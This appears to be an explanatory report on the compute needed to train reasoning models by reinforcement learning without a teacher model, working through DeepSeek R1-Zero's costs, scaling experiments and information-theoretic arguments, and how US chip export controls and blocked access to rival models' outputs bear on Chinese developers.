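# The compute needs of reasoning training without a teacher model, and how chip export controls bear on them

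## Training a model to reason without a teacher, and why chips enter into it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. It tries an approach, checks the result, and often goes back to try another. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-documented example. Developers can train such a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, or they can have it attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The first method requires access to a stronger model, and the American companies that own the strongest ones are trying to block Chinese competitors from using them. The second method doesn't require a stronger model, but it takes a lot of time on specialised chips, whose export the United States restricts. If a developer cannot use a stronger model's outputs, is it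 then limited by its supply of chips?

### Two routes from a base model

Both routes start from a base model, which a developer makes by pretraining a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model can continue almost any text, but it solves hard problems only sometimes.

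Distillation is the simpler way to teach a base model to reason. The developer collects problems with a stronger model's solutions and adjusts the base model to make those solutions more probable, token by token. This takes little data. While building R1, DeepSeek compiled about 800,000 worked examples from its own models, totalling some 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the pretraining text. The research organisation Epoch AI concluded from this step that a limited amount of training on reasoning traces can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, and suggested that this is why companies such as OpenAI might want to keep their traces secret.

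Distillation assumes a stronger teacher, as *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, and at the frontier there isn't one, so some developer must first train a model without a teacher. That developer can then use the model to teach its own smaller ones, as DeepSeek did with R1's outputs. Developers therefore need the more expensive training without a teacher mainly for their best models.

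A model can be trained to reason without a teacher through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open model, introduced the name. Earlier practice was to score a model's answers with a second neural network trained on human preferences. The Tülu team replaced that network with a simple verification function.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The sum of the first 50 odd numbers is 2,500, and a program can check whether a model's answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model of the same name, describes how such checks are used in training.

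The model generates a group of 16 rollouts, each a complete attempt. Sampling involves chance, so the attempts differ. A program compares each final answer with the reference and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (DeepSeek adds a reward for laying out the answer in the required format, which can be left aside here.) Each rollout then gets a score relative to its group:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

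Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach the correct answer, 2,500. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, it would have scored +3.87, so a success counts for more when it is rarer.

Finally, the training program changes the model's weights so that the tokens in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. It keeps the change small by capping how far one update can usefully shift a token's probability and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek used 32 problems and 512 attempts per step, then drew new attempts from the updated model.

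If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem and the computation is wasted. Epoch AI puts so much weight on the base model because a strong one succeeds often enough at the start of training for rewards to differ between attempts.

The method works with a strong base model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. This training used no worked solutions, and it raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

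Training without a teacher is also a wasteful way to learn. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to twice that, but the verifier returns only a single verdict at the end. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that this reward is sparse and carries no direct signal about the alternatives at each point. A teacher can give feedback on the full range of possible next tokens, though that feedback has not been checked against the right answer.

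*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that self-distillation needs 10 to 100 times less compute than training on sparse feedback to reach the same level of reasoning. In self-distillation, the "teacher" is the same model with access to extra feedback, a setup that *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) formalises. The figure is a textbook's summary with a very wide range, so it should not be used in calculations. But if it is even roughly right, sparse feedback accounts for much of the compute used, and a developer can make the feedback richer without anyone else's model.

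### What counts as teacher-free

Teacher-free training is reasoning training that uses the model's own attempts and automatic checks, with no outputs from a stronger model, though real training runs are less clear-cut.

Many of these training runs begin with a short supervised phase. R1-Zero had none, and its working was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained R1 itself on a few thousand "cold start" examples. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, had produced these by rewriting R1-Zero's correct attempts into readable prose. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) offers a test, in a different setting, that can help decide whether V3 counts as a teacher. The test is whether the model that produced the training targets shares a checkpoint with the model that learns from them. R1 comes close to meeting it, since V3 and R1-Zero descend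 from the same base. V3 was also the weaker reasoner, scoring 39.2% on AIME against R1's 79.8%, so the cold start did not depend on a stronger model.

The same test applies to graders. DeepSeek used V3 to judge some answers that fixed rules could not check, so the grader again came from the same model family. In *OPOD* (2026), by contrast, a separate teacher model grades the student's rollouts. The reward depends on the probability the teacher assigns to the student's correct answer, and on whether the student's working raises the probability the teacher assigns to the right answer. The student copies no text, but its reward still comes from another model's outputs, so the training is not teacher-free where that model is the stronger one.

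A teacher's influence is hardest to rule out in the base model. DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* that it pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. It also concedes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. Newer base models are exposed to more AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That is a share of pages, not of training data, and it is much lower, at 11.6%, for the most central sites.

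*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) shows that machine-written text in the training data can matter a good deal. When the researchers fixed only the first two tokens of the open base model Olmo-3-7B's response, so that it began with "Okay", its accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's later training data. The team then retrained the model twice from the same checkpoint, once on the original data and once on data with "chicken" in place of "okay". With "Chicken" as the fixed opening, the model retrained on the original data scored 2.4% and the one retrained on the altered data scored 37.2%.

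On this evidence, reinforcement learning on a small model may largely bring out habits that the model picked up from machine-written text. It is unclear how far this applies to DeepSeek's much larger model, R1-Zero, which kept changing throughout its training run, with words such as "wait" and "mistake" becoming five to seven times as frequent. Training without a teacher may still benefit from text that a stronger model wrote, but it needs no access to that model. Anyone who crawls the web gets such text for free, even if an American company has blocked their account.

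### Units of compute

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A GPU-hour is one accelerator running for one hour, so a count of GPU-hours means little without the name of the chip. Computation is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part.

Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, 2 to run the model forward and 4 to work out the corrections. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI puts the time at 2.66 million H800 GPU-hours, or around $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Each chip has a peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so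 utilisation, the share of the theoretical maximum actually achieved, was about 23%.

Utilisation can affect the number of GPU-hours needed as much as the FLOP count does. At 5% utilisation, the same pretraining would have taken about 12 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which chips do less efficiently than pretraining, so a FLOP count alone can understate how much hardware it needs.

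Both the base model and the reinforcement learning that follows require chips. DeepSeek reports that R1's reasoning training used 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, on top of the millions used to train the base model. Without that base model, the reinforcement learning would have had little existing ability to improve.

### When a constraint binds

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have also needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send chips to a data centre in any country if it supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said the requirement was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip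 restrictions.

Chinese developers may therefore be short of both chips and outputs from teacher models, and more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that distillation is one way for Chinese companies to improve their models when they lack compute, but that it helps only to a limited extent.

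The binding constraint is the input that would improve the result most if the developer had more of it, given what the developer already has of the others. Development economists use the same idea. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* describes how Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco rank the obstacles to a country's growth by how much growth removing each would yield.

A toy example helps. Economists often describe two inputs that partly substitute for each other with a formula that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research. One simple version is

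result = (½√compute + ½√outputs)²

where a unit of either input costs the developer the same effort to get.

| What the developer has | Result | With 20 more units of compute | With 20 more units of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 compute, 64 outputs | 36 | 49 | 43.3 |
| 16 compute, no outputs | 4 | 9 | 17.9 |

When a developer has plenty of a teacher model's outputs, compute is the limiting input. If it loses access to those outputs, it needs 144 units of compute, nine times what it had, to get back to 36, so its demand for chips rises sharply. Regaining the outputs would still help it most. "The shortage moves to chips" can thus mean that chips are the only input the developer can still add, which is true almost by definition. It can also mean that more chips would help the developer more than renewed access would, which only evidence can establish.

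The toy formula assumes how well compute can substitute for a teacher's outputs, and a different assumption changes the answer. If compute were a poor enough substitute, no amount of it could replace the outputs. R1-Zero is evidence against that extreme, since it learned to reason with no teacher's solutions in its reinforcement learning, but there is no good estimate of how well the two substitute. Whitfill and Wu studied a different pair, compute and research labour, at four AI companies. They found that the two were strong substitutes when they used compute itself as the input, and near-perfect complements when they instead counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. The formula also treats a teacher as equally useful to every student, but a teacher's value falls as the student catches up.

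The best evidence of whether chips or a teacher model's outputs limit a developer would come from a case where one changes and the other stays the same. If chips are the limit, a developer that gains or loses accelerators should speed up or slow down noticeably, and a blocked account should make little difference. The developer would also be likely to stop training runs while accuracy was still climbing. If outputs are the limit, extra chips should help little, and losing access to the teacher should have a visible effect on the next model. Neither may be the limit, since DeepSeek lists hard questions and a reliable verifier alongside compute as requirements for reinforcement learning, and a developer can run short of those.

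This question calls for several kinds of evidence, none of them sufficient alone. Arithmetic gives the least compute that a run of a given size needs, and scaling experiments show whether more compute still improves accuracy. Developers' disclosures show how much they actually used, though usually only for the final training run, and company accounts help to estimate what went into the surrounding experiments and failures. Hardware tests help to show whether a developer needs the restricted chips at all, while the export rules and supply figures help to show how many it can get. Developers know their own limits best, but they also have reasons to blame the export controls. Investigations of distillation can show that a developer thought another model's outputs worth taking, but many of the accusations come from its competitors. The events of 2026 are the closest thing to an experiment, but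 a flawed one, because access to both chips and teacher models' outputs tightened that year.

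## The arithmetic of a reinforcement-learning run

The compute needed for a reinforcement-learning run depends mostly on how much text the model writes during training. Each attempt at a problem takes computation twice, once when the model writes it and again when the training program uses it to adjust the weights. A few settings are therefore enough for a rough estimate, and DeepSeek has published nearly all of them for R1-Zero.

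### From attempts to GPU-hours

The number of tokens comes first:

tokens = problems per step × rollouts per problem × tokens per rollout × steps

Let N be the number of active parameters. Writing a token takes one forward pass through the network, or about 2N FLOP, and training on it afterwards costs the usual 6N. That makes 8N per token, the figure in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026). In runs that use a reference copy of the model, as R1-Zero's did, the copy has to process every token too, which adds 2N and brings the total to 10N, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026):

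FLOP = 10 × N × tokens

Chip speed converts this into time, with 3,600 for the seconds in an hour:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to know from outside. In the main text of *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining, but their appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning.

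The formula also omits most of the computation for attention, the part of the network that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI calculates that in DeepSeek-V3, attention takes as many operations as the rest of the network once there are about 5,000 earlier tokens. Tokens in a 10,000-token attempt have 5,000 tokens before them on average, so generating the attempt takes about 4N operations per token instead of 2N. The omission affects the training passes less, and for attempts of R1-Zero's length the formula's estimate is only somewhat too low.

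### R1-Zero's run

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 × 16 attempts, or 5.3 million attempts in all. Each step was one update, and DeepSeek made 16 updates from each batch of 8,192 attempts. N is 37 billion.

The calculation still needs the average length of an attempt, which *DeepSeek-R1* shows only as a curve on a chart. Epoch AI read about 4,000 tokens off an early version of that chart, which covered the first 8,000 steps. Attempts became much longer after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, found that the finished model used an average of 11,000 tokens per puzzle. The average over the whole run probably lies between these two figures.

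DeepSeek reports that the run took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. An H800 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers (the higher peak quoted earlier for V3 was for 8-bit ones). At full speed throughout, the chips would have done 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Comparing that ceiling with the formula gives the utilisation:

| Average length of an attempt | Tokens written | FLOP | Implied utilisation |
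|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 21 billion | 0.8 × 10²² | 2% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 4% |
| 11,000 tokens | 59 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 6% |

We can also estimate the compute from the GPU-hours by assuming a utilisation. The 5% to 20% in Denain and Wu's main text gives roughly 2 × 10²² to 7 × 10²² FLOP. The two methods agree near the bottom of that range. To reach the top, attempts would have had to average more than 20,000 tokens, even counting the compute used for attention, and nothing suggests that they did. The 1% to 10% in Denain and Wu's appendix therefore fits R1-Zero better.

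Either way, this run was small compared with the base model's pretraining, using under 4% of its 2.66 million GPU-hours and about 0.5% to 2% of its FLOP.

Part of the time probably went on waiting. A model writes one token after another, and extra chips can't speed up a single long attempt very much. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens a second, according to Epoch AI. At that speed an attempt that ran to the original limit of 32,768 tokens would take 11 minutes, and one that ran to the later limit would take 22. If a single attempt in each of the 650 batches went to the limit, those attempts alone would account for around 143 of the 198 hours. DeepSeek used a technique to speed up the longest attempts, so the real figure was presumably lower. But a developer that doubled its chips would not have halved the time. (The hardware reasons for low utilisation come later.)

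### The $294,000 model

Training R1 required more computing beyond R1-Zero's run. DeepSeek used the same 512 chips for roughly another 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and used 5,000 more GPU-hours to create the supervised examples. Including R1-Zero's run, the total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek published this sum in the peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*, and CTV News reported that it was the company's first estimate of R1's training costs.

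The sum excludes the base model. Adding V3's pretraining at the same price brings the total to about $5.6 million. DeepSeek says it first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, but it does not report the hours. The sum also excludes failed runs, salaries, collecting problems and test cases, and checking answers. Checking code requires running programs, which takes a lot of time, though not on accelerators.

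Even so, the run needed little accelerator time compared with what DeepSeek already had. The 2,048 H800s it used to pretrain V3 could have supplied all 147,000 GPU-hours in three days, if the work had spread evenly across them. A company with enough chips to pretrain the base model also had enough for this step, so losing access to a teacher would not by itself have made chips the limiting factor in a final run of this size.

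Before the disclosure, outsiders overestimated the size of the reasoning training. In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated R1-Zero's run at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million. A later Epoch AI article repeated the estimate and put it at about 20% of the pretraining cost. DeepSeek had not yet said how many attempts it used per step, so Epoch AI borrowed the settings from an earlier DeepSeek paper, which used 1,024 problems with 64 attempts each, or 65,536 attempts per step. The real number was 512. Epoch AI had flagged this assumption as the largest uncertainty in its calculation.

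The disclosed hardware could not have done 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 198 hours even at 100% utilisation. The true figure was roughly 10 to 40 times lower. The cost estimate was only about five times too high, because a second error partly cancelled the first. Epoch AI assumed 23% utilisation, about the same as in pretraining, and called a figure near 5% unrealistic. The token counts suggest that DeepSeek got around 5%.

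### Longer and harder problems

R1-Zero trained mostly on competition mathematics, short programs and multiple-choice science. Developers have since moved towards tasks that take a model far longer, such as fixing a fault in a large piece of software. Rollout length then becomes the largest factor in the compute needed. Suppose a model of V3's size made 5.3 million attempts of a million tokens each. At 5% utilisation the formula gives about 11 million GPU-hours, four times as many as V3's pretraining. The formula also leaves out attention, which at that length would use much more compute than everything the formula counts. Nobody needs to make that many attempts at such long tasks, but the example shows how longer rollouts could quickly turn reinforcement learning from a small part of the training compute into the largest.

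Harder problems raise the number of rollouts as well, because more groups contain no success and so teach the model nothing. *Knapsack RL* (2025) gives the chance of a mixed group for a model that solves a problem with probability p and makes n independent attempts:

chance of a signal = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every attempt succeeds and that every attempt fails. For hard problems, only the chance that every attempt fails is large enough to matter.

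| Share of attempts that succeed | Chance that 16 attempts give a signal | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 81% | 22 |
| 1% | 15% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2,300 |

Each time the success rate drops tenfold, getting a useful group takes about ten times as many attempts. If those attempts are also ten times as long, it takes about a hundred times as much compute.

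A developer can avoid this use of compute by setting aside problems that are too hard until the model has improved, or by giving partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested partial credit on programming problems that a model had never solved in any attempt, which left ordinary training nothing to learn from. Rewarding the share of test cases passed got the model started, but progress soon levelled off. Switching back to the all-or-nothing reward then worked because some attempts now succeeded. Partial credit of this kind suits tasks with separately checkable parts, such as programs with many test cases, but not problems with a single numerical answer.

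The remaining term is the number of steps. How many are worth running depends on whether accuracy keeps rising, which can't be calculated and has to be tested by experiment.

### How much one verdict can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning uses compute far less efficiently than pretraining does, because the verifier returns only one verdict per attempt.

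Ord measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of pretraining text. Ord puts the realistic figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because most tokens are fairly easy to guess from the preceding text. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail verdict on a whole attempt provides at most 1 bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and a hundredth of that for a long software task of a million tokens. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

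Even the single bit is a maximum, because a verdict that was easy to predict carries less. The formula, as *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives it, is

bits per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The pass-or-fail result of one attempt carries an average of 1 bit of information when half the attempts succeed, 0.81 bits when a quarter succeed, and 0.54 bits when one in eight succeeds. When one in a hundred succeeds, the average is 0.08 bits, so 16 attempts at such a problem yield about 1.3 bits in total.

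R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts yielded at most 5.3 million bits of verdicts, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 3 bits each, offered 44 trillion bits. On the figures in the middle row of the first table, reinforcement learning provided about 40,000 times less information per FLOP than pretraining, which is consistent with Ord's ratio. Yet the model's AIME score rose fivefold during the run, with only a ten-millionth of the bits that pretraining had offered, so the number of bits doesn't measure how useful the training was.

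*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests why reinforcement learning works despite providing far fewer bits of information than pretraining. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, and most of those predictions have little to do with solving a given problem. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on whether the model solved the problem, so nearly all of the bits bear on the task.

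Part of the essay's evidence is that models improve less by imitating their own successful attempts than by reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because text that a model wrote itself contains little that is new to it, so both methods mainly teach it which attempts succeeded. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the explanation more directly. It finds that only a small fraction of token positions carry the useful signal, across models trained with three different algorithms. If a good reasoner differs from its base model at only a few decision points, a few million bits could be enough. The standard method still spreads its update over every token of every attempt, which suggests that developers could get the same improvement with less compute.

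Ord himself concedes some of this, noting that his figures are ceilings, that partial credit could raise them, and that much of the text on the internet is of little value to a user. He guesses that the shortage of information will make models narrower, so that they become very good at what developers train them on but learn less about other things. The essay agrees that reinforcement learning can't teach something as large as a language from scratch. It works when the base model can already almost do the task, and developers increasingly get the model to that point by first training it on text that resembles the task.

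The number of bits is thus a poor guide to what a run will achieve, but it helps explain how compute needs grow. A verdict on a million-token attempt carries no more information than one on a 10,000-token attempt, but the longer attempt takes at least a hundred times as much compute. R1-Zero needed little compute partly because its attempts were short.

### What a teacher saves

The compute saving from a teacher looks modest at first, at 25% to 40% per token. Training on a ready-made solution takes 6N operations per token, against 8N or 10N for the model's own attempt, because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

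Training on a teacher's solutions reduces compute mostly because the developer's model doesn't have to make repeated attempts at each problem. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) calculates how much compute those attempts take. If a model with N parameters needs R tries to produce one correct solution of D tokens, generating all the tries takes 2RND FLOPs, and training on the correct one takes another 6ND. A model that succeeds once in four tries uses 14ND, a little over twice the 6ND needed to train on a teacher's solution. One that succeeds once in a hundred uses 206ND, or about 34 times as much. Reinforcement learning takes still more compute because it also trains on the failed attempts. If the model never succeeds, search can't produce a correct solution to train on, but training on a teacher's solution still takes 6ND.

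DeepSeek's own pipeline gives an idea of how much accelerator time a teacher's solutions save on a large model. On the way to R1, the company went back to V3-Base and trained it on its 800,000 worked examples, most of which came from an intermediate version of R1. The resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME before any further reinforcement learning, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base. The supervised training covered 4.3 billion tokens two or three times over. At V3's pretraining utilisation, that comes to around 2,000 GPU-hours, about a fiftieth of the 101,000 that R1-Zero's run took.

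OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, its reasoning model of the time, according to Epoch AI. Buying the 4.3 billion tokens of those solutions at that price would have cost $258,000, more than the $202,000 cost of R1-Zero's run, although OpenAI did not sell o1's full working. At R1's own price of $2.20 per million, they would have cost under $10,000. Distillation reliably saves chips, but whether it also saves money depends on the teacher's price.

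Direct comparisons on smaller models show savings in the same direction:

- The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, starts from an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning took it to 67.6% for 17,920 GPU-hours. A larger teacher that graded every token of the student's own attempts took it to 74.4% for 1,800.
- Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* repeated the second method and raised a similar model from 60% to 70%. It puts the saving at 9 to 30 times, compared with imitating more of a teacher's finished solutions, which it reckons would cost about as much as reinforcement learning. The range depends on whether the cost of producing those solutions counts.
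- *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on just 920 solutions with 16 chips. It gives the usual requirement for reinforcement learning at that size as more than 64 chips for more than 48 hours.

A teacher can also shorten the reinforcement learning that follows. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods* trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 46,000 ready-made solutions and then gave it only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, using 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. Mixing one expert solution into each group of eight throughout a longer run used nearly twice as much compute and gave worse results.

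The benefit of distillation varies a lot, though. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compiles benchmark averages from two companies. DeepSeek's distilled model scored 71.6, while its counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning scored 58.5. The gap for the French company Mistral was under two points, 60.7 against 58.9.

The teachers in these companies' comparisons were mostly the companies' own larger models. Grading every token also requires the probability the teacher assigns to each token the student wrote. A developer can get these probabilities from its own model but not from purchased text. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), some developers now use self-distillation instead.

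An outside teacher therefore mainly saves a developer the search that produces its first strong reasoner. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours for that search in R1-Zero, and creating the supervised data afterwards took only 5,000. A developer would have to search again whenever it moved to problems that its best model could hardly ever solve, and searching takes the most compute on those problems.

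## Experiments on what more reinforcement-learning compute buys

R1-Zero's training used a small fraction of the chips DeepSeek had. A developer that lost access to its teacher model could run such training for much longer, but that helps only if accuracy keeps rising. Several teams have tested whether it does by training models well past the usual stopping point, or by changing one part of the training at a time.

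### A curve with a ceiling

For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such tests. They ran them on Nvidia's GB200, a newer and faster chip than DeepSeek's H800, and called their final training recipe ScaleRL. In the longest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, for 100,000 GPU-hours. They also trained Llama 4 Scout for about 50,000 GPU-hours. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

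The training problems came from a set of about 53,000 maths problems. The team held back 1,000 of them and, every 100 training steps, had the model attempt each one 16 times. The share of correct attempts is the pass rate, and it followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is the number of GPU-hours used so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited training. M is the midpoint, the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B is the steepness. When B is higher, more of the gain happens near the midpoint.

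For the 100,000-hour run, the fitted ceiling was 0.645, the steepness 1.70 and the midpoint 10,909 GPU-hours. The formula then gives the value of each doubling:

| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain reached | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 9% | |
| 5,500 | 24% | 15 points |
| 10,900 (midpoint) | 50% | 26 points |
| 21,800 | 76% | 26 points |
| 43,600 | 91% | 15 points |
| 87,300 | 97% | 6 points |

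The doubling just before the midpoint and the one just after it add the same amount, but the later one takes twice as many hours. The last doubling of the actual run, from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, added about 5% of the possible gain, which is at most 3 percentage points of pass rate. Each of those hours added about a thirty-sixth as much as an hour just before the midpoint.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it predicted the rest closely. This was a fairly mild test, since little change remained to predict. The comparison with a power law, the usual curve for pretraining, is more informative. A power law fitted to the same hours predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the model was levelling off near 65%.

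The ceiling is much harder to estimate from a short run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to its own training runs, one that levels off and one that rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. Both fit the data well over the observed range. A developer whose model's accuracy is still climbing therefore can't easily tell whether ten times as many chips would bring a large gain or almost none.

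ScaleRL's runs also involved imitation. Before the reinforcement learning, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on a curated mix of reasoning traces, for a total of 32 billion tokens over about four passes. The curve therefore shows what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has already seen many worked solutions. R1-Zero started without seeing any such solutions, so its curve could have a different shape.

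### What raises the ceiling

Some uses of compute raise the ceiling itself. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to several variants of their recipe:

| Variant | Ceiling | Steepness | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
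| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer attempts and larger batches each raised the accuracy ceiling by 3.5 points, but with either change the model needed more than four times as many GPU-hours to make half of its possible gain. At 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe has made 79% of its possible gain and the large-batch version only 21%. A developer short of chips would sensibly pick the standard settings and accept the lower ceiling. A chip shortage can therefore limit a model's accuracy even if its developer trains it until accuracy stops rising.

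The choice of algorithm mattered too, at least when the starting recipe was poor. The team began with a basic recipe and changed one thing at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. These changes raised the ceiling:

- **A different loss function**, the formula that turns scores into changes to the weights. CISPO and GSPO both beat the widely used DAPO by a large margin.
- **More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer.** The chips that generate attempts and the chips that train on them run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit numbers there reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.
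- **Dropping uninformative problems.** The team left out of each batch any problem on which all attempts got the same result, and permanently retired problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

Other choices mostly affected speed. The model reached a similar ceiling sooner when the generating chips kept working while the training chips updated it, because this cut idle time. Three ways of normalising the scores performed about equally well. Results were also about the same with 8, 16, 24 or 32 attempts per problem, as long as the total number of attempts per step stayed the same.

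The team then removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time only the efficiency changed. The ceilings all landed within 0.02 of each other, about the margin of error the team had measured by repeating the same run three times. Even the 32-bit fix hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout. The two sets of tests are compatible if the components' effects partly overlap, so that a good recipe can lose any one of them but a poor recipe needs several.

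A poor recipe can also make a run fail. The basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000, as the model began to exceed its length limit too often. More chips would only have made these runs fail sooner. But Chinese developers don't seem to be behind on recipes. The Chinese company MiniMax published both CISPO and the 32-bit fix before ScaleRL adopted them.

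### A better base model

The larger model in the ScaleRL tests overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at size more systematically. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. Within each model, the error rate fell as a power of compute:

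error rate = constant × C⁻ᵏ

If k were 0.1, for example, ten times the compute would cut errors by about a fifth. The fitted k rose with model size, so larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, but it rose towards a limit:

k = K ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

Here N is the number of parameters, K is the limit, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of K. Up to 32 billion parameters, larger models performed better for the same compute. Beyond that the advantage flattened, and the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because it could take more training steps for the same compute.

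These runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute in R1-Zero's run, and the models' answers averaged only around a thousand tokens. This may be why the curve shows no ceiling. Training on maths improved results on other maths benchmarks, but it hardly helped with code or science questions and made the larger models worse at a logic puzzle. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many fields would need to spend compute on training in each of them.

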